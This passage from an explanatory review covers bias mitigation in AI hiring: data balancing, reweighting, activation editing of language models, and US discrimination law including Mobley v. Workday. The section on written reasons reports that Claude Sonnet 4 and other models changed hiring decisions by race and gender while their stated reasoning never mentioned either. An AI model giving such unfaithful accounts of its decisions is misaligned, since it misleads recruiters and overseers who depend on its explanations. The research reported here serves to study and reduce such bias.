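The 0.92 is also less impressive than it looks. It is almost certainly one minus the average error, the usual measure of accuracy for this collection. Most people's scores are close to the average, so even a model that barely distinguishes between them makes small errors. The text-only model that Zhu and colleagues tested scored 0.88 on this measure, although it explained only 7% of the variation in the ratings. A remedy that lowered accuracy from 0.92 to 0.91 would therefore lose about a quarter of a good model's improvement over such a weak one, even though the drop looks small.

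### What balancing can remove

Data balancing can mean several things. Suppose a training set contains 600 men and 200 women, and raters gave a high rating to 60% of the men and 20% of the women.

| Training data | Men: high / low | Women: high / low | Share with high ratings: men / women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 360 / 240 | 40 / 160 | 60% / 20% |
| Equal group sizes | 120 / 80 | 40 / 160 | 60% / 20% |
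| Equal groups at each rating level | 40 / 160 | 40 / 160 | 20% / 20% |
| Reweighted | 300 / 300 | 100 / 100 | 50% / 50% |

Balancing group sizes helps when a model is inaccurate for a group because it was trained on too few examples. Black people appear in 11% of the First Impressions clips and Asian people in 3%, so a model learns mainly from white faces. But balancing the groups does not change the link between gender and ratings, and discarding clips until the three ethnic groups were equal would leave only about 900 of the 10,000.

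Equal groups at each rating level remove the link, because knowing someone's gender no longer helps to predict their rating. In the example, this costs half the data. Reweighting achieves the same independence without discarding anyone, by making some examples count more in training:

weight = (group's share × rating's share) ÷ share with both

Women are a quarter of the sample and half of all ratings are high, but the 40 women with high ratings are only 5% of the sample. Each of them therefore gets a weight of (0.25 × 0.5) ÷ 0.05 = 2.5. But the model then depends heavily on these 40 people, who may be unusual.

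Removing the link between gender and ratings makes sense when the link is an accident of data collection. If a researcher took men's clips mostly from professional channels and women's mostly from hobby channels, the men might get higher ratings for reasons that would not apply to job applicants. Balancing the data discourages the model from relying on gender to predict ratings.

*CLIP the Bias* (2024) describes an algorithm that simultaneously balances group sizes and removes correlations, such as the one between perceived gender and occupation. It reduced bias about as well as other methods that change the data before training, but did not outperform methods that change the training itself or adjust the model's decisions afterwards. Emerson, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) applied an open-source library of bias-mitigation tools to ratings of how confident speakers seemed. They report improvements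 for perceived gender, race, accent and age, but with only 233 videos, some of their groups were probably small.

### Why balancing cannot correct an unfair rating

Now suppose that 60% of the women in the example were as able as the men who got high ratings. The raters judged the men correctly, but gave low ratings to 80 of the 120 able women. Suppose also that a model can recognise both ability and gender in the videos.

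From the original data, the model learns that an able man always gets a high rating and an able woman gets one a third of the time (40 out of 120). Balancing at each rating level keeps all 200 women and discards only men, so the model still learns the one-third rate for able women. Reweighting counts the able women's high ratings as 40 × 2.5 = 100 and their low ratings as 80 × 0.625 = 50, so the model learns a rate of two-thirds, which is better but still unfair.

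If 60% of new applicants of each gender are able, the model will predict that 60% of the men get high ratings. For women, it will predict 20% after balancing at each level and 40% after reweighting. Both methods made the training data look fair by gender without correcting the 80 wrong ratings. An employer can correct them only with other evidence of ability, such as new ratings or later job performance.

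As in FairCVtest, a model that could not recognise gender would score equally able men and women alike, even if it were trained on the original, unbalanced data. But balancing leaves faces and voices in the videos, and gender was still almost completely recognisable in the matched sample that Booth and colleagues used.

### Balanced images that still revealed gender

An earlier experiment with photographs showed that balancing labels could leave gender differences in a model's predictions. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) trained models to recognise people's actions, such as cooking or lifting weights. They then tested how well a classifier could guess each person's gender from the correct label, and from the model's scores for all the possible actions. Random guesses would be right 50% of the time.

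| Training data and method | Gender guessed from labels | Gender guessed from model's scores | Model's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 68.3% | 76.9% | 0.401 |
| Balanced images | 54.0% | 74.8% | 0.339 |
| All images, with adversary | 68.3% | 62.7% | 0.379 |
| Balanced images, with adversary | 54.0% | 57.5% | 0.304 |

Balancing gave each action equal numbers of men and women, so the labels revealed little about gender, but the model's scores still revealed almost as much as before. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model was using unlabelled details. For example, if children often appear in pictures of cooking, the model may treat a child as a sign of cooking. Women appear with children more often than men do, so the model will then predict cooking more often for women.

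The same thing could happen in a video interview. A researcher can balance the numbers of men and women at each rating, but cannot balance every background, hairstyle and gesture that might affect a model's predictions.

The gap between 54.0% and 74.8% probably overstates how far the model went beyond its training labels. Each label is a single action, whereas the model gives every action a numerical score, and these scores can contain much finer detail. That extra detail cannot explain why balancing had so little effect, because the classifier received the model's scores both with and without balancing.

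Adversarial learning hid more of the gender information than balancing did and reduced accuracy less. Combining the two hid the most, but the F1 score fell by about a quarter, partly because training used only 60% of the images.

In a second collection of photographs, labelled by the objects in them, the researchers covered each person with a black box. The classifier still guessed gender correctly from the model's scores 64.0% of the time, compared with 70.5% before the people were covered. Objects and surroundings evidently reveal gender too, so blurring an applicant's face might not hide their gender.

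### Reweighting without protected attributes

All these methods need to know each person's gender or ethnicity during training, which an employer may not have recorded. Adversarially reweighted learning does without this information. A second network looks for the kinds of examples on which the main model makes large errors, and increases their weight:

weight of example i = 1 + n × kᵢ ÷ (sum of all k)

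Here n is the number of examples and kᵢ is the second network's output for example i. If four clips have outputs of 0, 0, 1 and 3, their weights are 1, 1, 2 and 4, so errors on the fourth clip count most when the main model is trained. The idea is that if a model performs badly for one group, that group's clips will have larger errors, and the second network can identify them without data on what the people have in common.

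Putra and colleagues added this method to a model that combines the words of an interview with measurements of the voice and face. They tested it on First Impressions and on 1,891 interview recordings from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation. The table shows their best version for each collection, with gaps between men and women in percentage points.

| Collection | Model | Correct decisions | Gap in pass rates | Gap among people with passing ratings |
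|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Impressions | Original | 49% | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| First Impressions | Reweighted | 66% | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| ETS | Original | 58% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ETS | Reweighted | 66% | 7.2 | 11.7 |

The reweighted models made more correct decisions, and the difference between their errors for men and women shrank in both collections. But the gender gap grew among people whom the human raters would have passed.

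The original models were poor points of comparison. The ETS model's other results, including a precision of 0.33, are what we would expect if it gave everyone the same decision. Such a model would have no gender gap in pass rates, but it would be useless for hiring. On First Impressions, the original model was right less than half the time. Putra and colleagues also stopped training the original models early but trained the reweighted ones for 200 passes through the data, so longer training may explain some of the improvement.

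The First Impressions gap fell from 1.7 points to 0.1, but this is also weak evidence of greater fairness. With 2,000 test clips, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 2 points. The human ratings had a gap of only 1.1 points, so there was little gender bias to remove. Ethnicity would have been a harder test, but the researchers examined only gender.

Biased ratings could even make this method harmful, because it cannot distinguish the model's errors about a group from the raters' errors. Suppose a model gives an able woman a high score, but prejudiced raters gave her a low one. The difference counts as a large error by the model, so the second network increases her weight, and the model learns to mark down women like her.

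### Averaging over groups

Zhu and colleagues took a causal approach. An ordinary model's prediction for a person with data X depends on which group c the person probably belongs to:

P(Y | X) = sum over groups of P(Y | X, c) × P(c | X)

The researchers aim to replace the last term with each group's share of the population:

P(Y | do(X)) = sum over groups of P(Y | X, c) × P(c)

Suppose a model would score the same behaviour 0.6 for a man and 0.5 for a woman. If half the population are women, the second formula gives both of them 0.55. This resembles Pope and Sydnor's method of including a protected attribute in training and then entering the same value for everyone when making predictions.

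The method therefore needs race, gender and age labels during training. It stores an average embedding for each combination of the three, such as young Asian women, and adds a weighted mixture of these averages to each person's embedding. The formula uses the same weights for everyone, but in the network the weights depend on how closely the person's embedding matches each average. The network could therefore add information about a person's group, so the formula does not guarantee fair predictions. A second module uses clusters of training examples to adjust for unlabelled influences, such as mood.

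On First Impressions, the method was slightly more accurate than the best of nine other models, with a correlation of 0.738 compared with 0.730. Its gaps were also smaller, at 0.058 for gender, 0.175 for race and 0.352 for age, compared with 0.070, 0.183 and 0.394 for that model.

The remaining age gap, 0.352, is large and hard to interpret. Zhu and colleagues define these gaps as differences in average predicted scores, but most scores in this collection are within about 0.12 of the average. The gap may be this large because the age groups are very small, or because it was calculated from yes-or-no predictions.

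None of the nine other models had any protection against bias, so the comparison does not show whether the method is better than reweighting or adversarial learning. The researchers also measured how removing each module affected accuracy, but not how it affected fairness.

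## Editing race and gender out of a language model's internal activations

An employer who uses an off-the-shelf language model cannot rebalance its training data, but can instruct it not to discriminate. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that such instructions worked in simple tests but failed once the prompt described a real company. They then edited the models' activations, the numbers a network computes at each layer as it processes text. This reduced most average gaps between groups to about one percentage point or less.

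### When anti-bias instructions stop working

Karvonen and Marks made four versions of each of 111 real résumés from IT workers, using names and pronouns that suggested a Black woman, a Black man, a White woman or a White man. They then asked language models whether to interview the applicant. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions. One was a brief reminder that discrimination is illegal. Another told the models neither to favour historically disadvantaged groups nor to discriminate against them.

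In the simple test, the average gap between Black and White applicants' interview rates was no more than 2 percentage points for any model. The researchers then added Meta's name, the job's location and text about the company's culture from its careers page. The gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 1.9 points to 11.6, and the gaps for GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash rose to between 6 and 9, all in favour of Black applicants. The models also tended to favour women over men, though usually by less.

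Stricter standards may explain part of the change. Mistral accepted 87% of applicants in the simple test, which left little room for a gap, but only 40% when the prompt described Meta. If applicants' scores follow bell curves, the Meta gap corresponds to a difference of about 0.30 standard deviations, which would have produced a gap of about 6 points in the simple test instead of the actual 1.9. So the company details seem to have changed how the model treated the two groups, as well as how many people it accepted.

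Asking the commercial models for a sentence or two of reasoning before the decision narrowed the racial gaps, although GPT-4o's was still almost 4 points. Telling the models to accept only applicants in the top 10% widened the gaps again. With that limit and one of the anti-bias instructions, GPT-4o accepted 12.6% of Black applicants and 6.3% of White ones. That gap is only about 6 points, but the adverse impact ratio is 0.50.

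Karvonen and Marks suspected that the models were responding to language about diversity on Meta's careers page. They deleted that language, but the gaps stayed about the same size. A description of Palantir, with the job in Texas, also produced gaps in favour of Black and female applicants.

Because every prompt contained an anti-bias instruction, these experiments cannot show how the instructions affected the gaps, if at all. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, compared prompts with and without such an instruction, using 60 résumés in a standard Japanese format. Without one, five models scored applicants with women's names 0.16 points higher on average, on a ten-point scale. Telling the models to ignore the applicant's name and gender made no meaningful difference. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) reports inconsistent results with Llama 3 8B.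 One technique, which prompts the model a second time, reduced a measure of bias for nationality and physical appearance but increased it for sexual orientation.

### College names as clues to race

In another test, Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added a line saying the applicant belonged to a college's alumni technology network. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, where most students are White. With the Meta description, Mistral and Gemma-3 12B each favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges by 7.6 points on average.

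A college name also carries information about prestige, region and academic focus, so the gap may not be due to race. The researchers limited the effect of region by choosing one college of each kind in Washington and one of each in Atlanta. Prestige probably does not explain the direction of the gap, because national rankings usually place Georgetown and Emory above Howard and Morehouse. But something else the models associated with the colleges could still have caused it.

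### Written reasons that leave out race and gender

Employers may not be able to catch this kind of bias by reading the model's reasoning. Karvonen and Marks checked the reasoning of Claude Sonnet 4 in a setting where it accepted Black and female applicants 10 to 11 percentage points more often. They looked at the 63 résumés for which the decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender, and found no mention of either in the reasoning.

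One of these résumés described long experience in military IT. The model accepted it under the name Tamika Williams, with the explanation that the skills would transfer to a private company. It rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker, and one reason it gave was that the experience was mainly in government and the military. Each explanation sounds reasonable by itself, so a recruiter who saw only one would have no reason to suspect bias.

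Some of the 63 decisions may have been so close that any change of name could have reversed them. In those cases, there would have been no racial or gender preference to report. But random changes would not favour one group by 10 points, so they cannot explain the overall pattern.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, found similar but smaller gaps using the same résumé data. They tested seven models that wrote out their reasoning before deciding. Five favoured women and five favoured applicants with Black-sounding names, typically by 3 to 5 points, while mentioning gender or race in less than a third of the decisions that changed.

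On one race-related test, Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned race in 67.5% of its initial responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But a mention does not prove that race affected the decision. When assessing loans, for example, Grok sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant.

### How affine concept editing works

Karvonen and Marks used affine concept editing, which changes the model's activations while it reads an application. The method is related to the linear erasure methods described earlier for text embeddings. They prepared the edit with short, artificial decision scenarios from an earlier study, not with the test résumés.

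To find a direction for race, the researchers ran the model on scenarios about White people and about Black people, and averaged its activations for each group at every layer. They subtracted one average from the other and divided each difference by that activation's standard deviation, because some activations vary much more than others. They then rescaled the result to a length of 1 to get the direction u.

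If r₁ and r₂ are the two groups' average activations, the midpoint between the groups along this direction is

b = ½ × (r₁ · u + r₂ · u)

When the model reads a new application, the edit replaces each list of activations v with

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

Here v · u is the activations' position along the race direction. The edit moves that position to the midpoint and leaves everything at right angles to the direction unchanged. The researchers did the same for gender and applied both edits at every layer, to every word or part of a word.

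Suppose White applicants average 6 along the race direction and Black applicants average 2. The edit moves every applicant to the midpoint, 4, so an applicant at 5.5 moves down and one at 1 moves up. Suppose also that the rest of the model subtracts half a point from an applicant's score for each unit along this direction. Before the edit, White applicants lose 3 points on average and Black applicants lose 1, and after it every applicant loses 2.

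A simpler edit would move everyone to 0. This would also remove the difference, but it could produce activations unlike the model's normal ones. In preliminary tests, this edit left Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers, so the researchers used the midpoint.

Race may still be recoverable after the edit, because dividing by the standard deviations changes the direction that the edit removes. Suppose the groups' averages differ by 2 on each of two activations, and the second activation varies twice as much as the first. The edit removes the direction (2, 1), which leaves the averages 0.4 apart on the first activation and 0.8 apart on the second. A linear probe could use those differences to predict race, whereas LEACE would remove them. Karvonen and Marks wanted to change the decisions rather than erase all information about race and gender, so they measured interview rates.

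### What the edit changed

The researchers tested the edit on four open-weight models. The table shows the gaps in percentage points before and after the edit, averaged over the four anti-bias instructions. A positive number means the model favoured Black applicants, historically Black colleges or women. The General Motors prompts also included an instruction to accept only the top 10%.

| Model | Race, Meta | Race, General Motors | College, Meta | Gender, Meta |
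|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 → −0.6 | 5.7 → 0.2 | 7.6 → −1.0 | 6.8 → 2.4 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 → 0.2 | 5.3 → −0.6 | 7.6 → −2.1 | 2.6 → 0.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 → 0.5 | 2.5 → 0.0 | 2.6 → 1.0 | 2.0 → 1.1 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 → −0.5 | 5.3 → 0.5 | 2.3 → 0.3 | 0.3 → −0.5 |

The college results are the most interesting because the researchers had learned the race direction from scenarios without these colleges. The results suggest that the models represent a typically Black name and a historically Black college in partly the same way. They also support the view that race, rather than region or prestige, caused much of the college gap. Alternatively, the edit may have made the models less sensitive to small details of any kind. Researchers could test this by checking whether the edit also reduced gaps unrelated to race or gender.

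Karvonen and Marks describe the remaining bias as typically under 1% and always below 2.5%, but that upper limit applies only to averages across instructions. After the edit, Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points with one instruction, up from 3.6 before it, and favoured men by 3.2 points with another. These gaps partly cancel out in the average of 0.7, but an employer would probably use only one instruction. Some of the variation may be due to chance, since each rate comes from about 222 decisions on 111 résumés.

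The edit also changed how many people the models accepted. Before it, Gemma-3 12B accepted 48% of White applicants and 59% of Black applicants for the Meta job. Afterwards, it accepted 67% of both. Because 67% is higher than both original rates, the edit must have made the model more lenient as well as removing the racial gap. Mistral became stricter with Black applicants, whose acceptance rate fell from 46% to 33%, while the rate for White applicants stayed at about 33%. An employer with a fixed number of interviews would have to adjust for such changes, for example by ranking applicants by the model's confidence in "yes".

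The researchers checked for wider damage with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. Scores fell by 0.1 points for Mistral, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. The small losses for the first two models suggest that the edit did little general harm. But MMLU does not measure whether a model can pick the better of two applicants, and the hiring prompts contained no detailed job requirements for judging applicants.

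### An earlier edit that depended on the prompt

In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) had less success with two smaller models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B. Their hiring prompts gave a job title and the applicant's name, experience, degree and number of referrals. Gemma accepted 69.5% of applicants with White names and 62.0% of those with Black names, a gap in the opposite direction to those at Meta.

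The researchers measured bias by giving the same qualifications to applicants with White, Black, Asian and Latino names, and calculating how much the decisions varied between groups. The score is 0 if the name never matters and 50 if two groups are always accepted and two always rejected. Telling Gemma not to discriminate by race, gender or religion raised its score from 8.6 to 20.3. Stressing that these characteristics must not influence the decision lowered it to 0, but only because the model rejected everyone.

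Nguyen and Tan then searched Gemma's activations for 500 directions that carried information about race. They looked for directions where copying one applicant's values to another would change the decision in the same way as swapping their names. For hiring, the two changes gave the same decision up to 84% of the time. Replacing each applicant's values with an average over all four groups lowered the bias score by 38%, while the acceptance rate rose by only 2 points.

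Directions learned from university admissions prompts also worked for hiring, where they lowered the bias score by 63%. But they failed when the researchers presented the admissions information as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, because the acceptance rate fell from 41% to 4% along with the bias score. When the prompt stated the applicant's race outright, the edit reduced bias no more than replacing all the activations at that layer with an average did. With LLaMA, the edit reduced bias in admissions but not in hiring.

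It is unclear why Karvonen and Marks got better results. Their models were larger, and they removed one direction each for race and gender at every layer, whereas Nguyen and Tan edited many directions at a single layer. Nobody appears to have compared the two methods on the same models and prompts.

The two measures of bias also differ. Suppose a model reviews 222 pairs of applications that are identical except for the name, and accepts only the Black applicant in 20 pairs and only the White applicant in another 20. The gap in interview rates is zero, but the measure that Nguyen and Tan used would count all 40 pairs, because the name decided the outcome in each. Names may therefore still affect individual decisions even if the gap is near zero after the edit.

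### Newer models and other groups

Karvonen and Marks tested models from 2024 and 2025, and nobody appears to have published a replication of the edit on newer ones. The original bias may also be smaller in some recent models. Gao and colleagues found no significant racial or gender gap in GPT-5.4 mini, a March 2026 model, even though their prompts named real employers and locations. But the prompts did not describe company culture, so more detailed ones might have produced a gap.

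A model that hires groups at equal rates can still represent them differently. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) looked for a direction in the activations of three small open-weight models that represents expertise. Shifting activations along this direction changed hiring rates, in one case from 78% to 53%. Applicants' average positions along it differed by race and gender, although their hiring rates did not differ significantly. This difference may not predict future bias, because in Llama 3 8B, rejected applicants often scored higher for expertise than accepted ones, so a higher score was not necessarily an advantage.

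The edit covered only Black and White applicants and men and women. It omitted disability, which is important according to Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*. They tested 29 models on artificial applicants for 177 occupations. Models with post-training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and human preferences, selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black applicants 8% more often than White ones, but selected disabled applicants 6% less often than others.

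The researchers compared ten models before and after post-training to find out where these preferences came from. The advantages for women and Black applicants grew about fivefold, and the penalty for disabled applicants grew about two and a half times. This may help explain the direction of the gaps at Meta. But the models also gave each qualification about three to five times as much weight after post-training, whereas before it qualifications had little effect on their decisions. Much of the growth in these preferences may therefore reflect a stronger response to everything in the application, rather than something the models learned specifically about race or gender.

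An engineer could try to add a direction for disability, but would need to check its effect on other groups. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) tested four methods, including one that changes activations, on ten models and found that reducing one kind of bias often made another worse. That study measured stereotypes in text, so the side effects on hiring decisions could differ.

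With a commercial model, only the developer could apply such an edit, because employers have no access to the activations. An employer can delete names instead, as Hoffstedde and colleagues did with an automatic filter. This removed nearly all of the gender gap, but that result was practically guaranteed because the men's and women's résumés differed only in the name. The filter also caused GPT-4o to refuse to assess 42% of the filtered résumés. Real applications would still contain other clues to race or gender, such as colleges and the hobbies and languages that Tan and colleagues studied.

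## Employment law: Workday, and which corrections are allowed

Derek Mobley is suing the software company Workday, alleging that its screening tools put applicants like him at a disadvantage because of their race, age and disabilities. Mobley is Black and over 40, and has anxiety and depression. His résumé lists Morehouse College, which Karvonen and Marks used as a clue to race. Courts have so far ruled on which claims can proceed and what evidence the two sides can obtain, but not on whether he is right.

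### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating people worse because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means using a practice that harms one group more than others without adequate justification, even if nobody intended the harm.

The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required workers to have a high-school education or pass a general intelligence test. These requirements excluded more Black workers than white ones, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled that Duke Power had broken the law anyway.

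Removing a protected attribute from the data is a better defense against a disparate-treatment claim than against a disparate-impact claim. A vendor whose software never receives an applicant's race can argue that it did not treat anyone differently because of race. But Duke Power's requirements did not mention race either, and they still had an unlawful effect.

The defence is incomplete even against a claim of disparate treatment. At a 2024 hearing, Judge Rita Lin asked Workday's lawyers about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells a tool that rejects everyone from historically Black colleges, without telling employers. Such a tool would not need a race column, but the vendor would have deliberately chosen a proxy for race.

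### What Mobley alleges

Mobley says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and received no offers. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Another was for a job at Hewlett Packard that he says matched the contract work he was already doing there. He also alleges that Workday's tools learn from biased data, and that its personality tests can reveal mental health conditions.

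These facts made his claim plausible, which was all the court required at that stage, but they are weak evidence of discrimination. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. If each application independently had that chance of success, 100 straight rejections would happen about one time in 2,700. But a person with a 1% chance each time would have a 37% chance of 100 straight rejections even without discrimination.

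Workday denies the claims. It told HR Dive that its technology considers only job qualifications, not protected traits, and that its customers control their own hiring. The point about qualifications mainly addresses disparate treatment, since a college or graduation year may count as a qualification and still be a proxy for a protected trait.

### The rulings so far

Workday first argued that, as a software vendor, it was not covered by laws that apply to employers. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that Workday could be liable as an agent of its customers, because they had allegedly delegated part of the job of rejecting applicants to it. She said a spreadsheet's maker would not be an agent if an employer used the spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, because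 the software would take no part in deciding whom to hire.

The order also distinguishes leakage from intentional discrimination. Lin found it plausible that Workday's tools could infer Mobley's race and age from his degree from Morehouse and his graduation in 1995. But she dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because he had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday intended to disadvantage anyone. Knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not enough to prove intent. The disparate impact claims survived because they do not require proof of intent.

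In the court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Lin allowed Mobley to invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age claim. The group includes only people whose applications went through Workday's AI features, but excludes anyone screened only on criteria the employer had chosen (Strydom, 2026, *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*). One of the tools in dispute, Candidate Skills Match, compares an application with the job posting and rates the match as strong, good, fair or low.

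In March 2026, Lin rejected Workday's argument that federal age discrimination law allows only employees, not applicants, to sue for disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts in other parts of the country have read the law as Workday does. Bussing reports in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that Lin also dismissed a disability claim by an applicant with asthma and a history of cancer, because the complaint did not explain how the software could have detected either condition.

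The applicant then added an explanation based on proxies, alleging that hiring algorithms can pick up medical leave, or patterns in a person's history that suggest treatment and recovery. On June 22, Lin let the revised claim proceed, along with claims under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood note in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Lin dismissed another applicant's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had not asked for permission to add it. Neither the allegation nor the ruling establishes that Workday's tools penalise career gaps.

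### The missing evidence

Workday has tested Candidate Skills Match for bias, but the plaintiffs cannot see the results. In May 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects the testing data because Workday's lawyers selected the data and used the results to give legal advice (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). She also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data. In July, the court found that Workday did not possess that data, even though it is stored on Workday's servers, because the customers' accounts are password-protected and Workday's contracts restrict its access.

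In September, the plaintiffs asked Lin to let them represent nationwide classes of applicants in claims of race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked her to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of these people, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained did not include it. Lin will hear both requests on March 9, 2027.

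Dropping the age column makes it harder to check whether older applicants do worse, as the lack of age data here shows. The plaintiffs could estimate ages from graduation years, much as HireVue's researchers estimated them from video thumbnails, but errors in the estimates would tend to obscure any real difference.

Workday also points out that applicants reported the same outcomes (rejection or silence) from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence in its favour, because most applications fail anyway. A better test would compare the success rates of older and younger applicants with the features on and off.

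### How a disparate impact case works

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers job discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. Its disparate impact claims have three steps:

1. The applicants must show that a particular practice causes unequal outcomes.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If it does, the applicants can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

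Suppose an employer used the model from the study by Booth and colleagues, which combined words, voices and faces, on a much larger pool of applicants, and women passed at 0.76 times the rate of men. That difference could satisfy the first step. Leakage might help explain how the model produced the difference, but it could not satisfy the first step on its own.

At the second step, the model's agreement with research assistants' ratings would be weak evidence that the model predicts job performance. Evidence like HireVue's, which compared scores with later performance, would be stronger.

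At the third step, the applicants could point to the model that used only words, which was almost as accurate and had a ratio of 0.87. The version without the most gender-revealing features had the same ratio but was less accurate, so an employer could more easily argue that it was not equally effective.

In an age claim, an employer can defend itself by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and there is no third step in which the applicant can win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative existed. Evidence of such an alternative might therefore help a woman suing under Title VII more than it would help the older applicants in Mobley's case.

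### The legal status of the four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule comes from guidelines that four federal agencies adopted in 1978. The agencies use it to decide when to treat a difference in selection rates as evidence of disparate impact. It is not a statute, and courts can rely on tests of statistical significance instead. A ratio below 0.8 does not prove a violation, because the practice may be justified or the sample may be too small. An employer with a ratio above 0.8 can still face liability. For example, with 10,000 applicants from each group, pass rates of 50% and 45% give a ratio of 0.90, but chance would almost never produce a gap that large.

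The guidelines cover race, sex and ethnicity, but not age or disability, so the rule does not directly apply to the age and disability claims against Workday.

### The federal memo and the states

The federal government now wants to make disparate impact much harder to prove. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), dated June 9, that the 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional. It argues that the guidelines push employers to make decisions based on race to avoid being sued.

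The DOJ memo keeps the three steps but interprets them in employers' favour, so Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) went too far in reporting that the memo had declared disparate impact liability itself unconstitutional. The memo presumes that selection procedures are job-related, and would hold an employer liable only if a practice had no plausible connection with the job. The combined interview model would then probably pass the second step easily. But this presumption is hard to reconcile with the statute, which requires the employer to "demonstrate" job-relatedness.

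The memo binds only the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which had asked for it, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Private plaintiffs can still sue, so Mobley's case continues. However, he has lost the EEOC as a potential ally. It had supported him earlier in the case, but in April 2025 President Trump ordered it to stop enforcing the law on the basis of disparate impact, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

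The memo does not change state law, and several states have rules that go in the other direction. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. California's regulations, in force since October 2025, apply its discrimination law to automated hiring systems and define a proxy as a characteristic closely correlated with a protected one. A Connecticut law that took effect in October 2026 stops employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). The Illinois and California rules predate the memo, and they give applicants a legal route that does not depend on federal enforcement.

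### Which corrections the 1991 ban covers

An employer that finds a disparity also faces legal limits on correcting it, because most methods of reducing bias need data on protected attributes. In the 1980s, the US Employment Service converted scores on an aptitude test into percentiles within racial groups. A Black applicant who did better than 60% of Black test-takers ranked equally with a white applicant who did better than 60% of white test-takers, even if their raw scores differed. Congress banned this in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which forbids employers to adjust scores, use different cutoffs or "otherwise alter the results" of employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

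The ban predates machine learning, and how it applies to most of the methods in the table is still unsettled. The methods differ mainly in whether the software needs an applicant's own group as an input when it scores that person.

| Correction | When it needs the attribute | Likely position under the ban |
|---|---|---|
| A different cutoff for each group | Scoring | Prohibited |
| Standardising features within each gender | Training and scoring | Probably prohibited |
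| Adversarial learning, balancing or concept erasure | Training | Disputed, but probably allowed |
| Including the attribute, then entering one value for everyone | Training | Disputed, but probably allowed |

Separate cutoffs for groups defined by race or sex are plainly unlawful, although they would be one way to follow the advice of Rambachan and colleagues. Within-group standardisation, which did not even reliably hide gender in the interview study, changes the features before there is a score to adjust, so an employer could argue that the ban does not apply. But a man and a woman with identical measurements could receive different scores solely because of their gender, which is very close to what Congress prohibited and also looks like disparate treatment.

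Adversarial learning and balancing use the gender of people in the training data, but the finished model applies the same calculation to every applicant, so two people with the same answers get the same score. Pauline Kim, an American law professor, argued in the *California Law Review* in 2022 that the law does not treat every use of race in building a model as discrimination, and that many ways of removing bias need no special justification.

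Two court decisions support a distinction between designing a test and changing its results. In *Hayden v. County of Nassau* (1999), a federal appeals court allowed a county to choose which parts of a police exam to count after examining their effect on Black applicants, because the county scored everyone the same way. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven for discarding a promotion exam on which white firefighters had done better, but wrote that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to be fair to all races. Retraining a model before anyone applies resembles designing a test, while replacing it after seeing who made the shortlist looks more like New Haven's decision to discard its exam.

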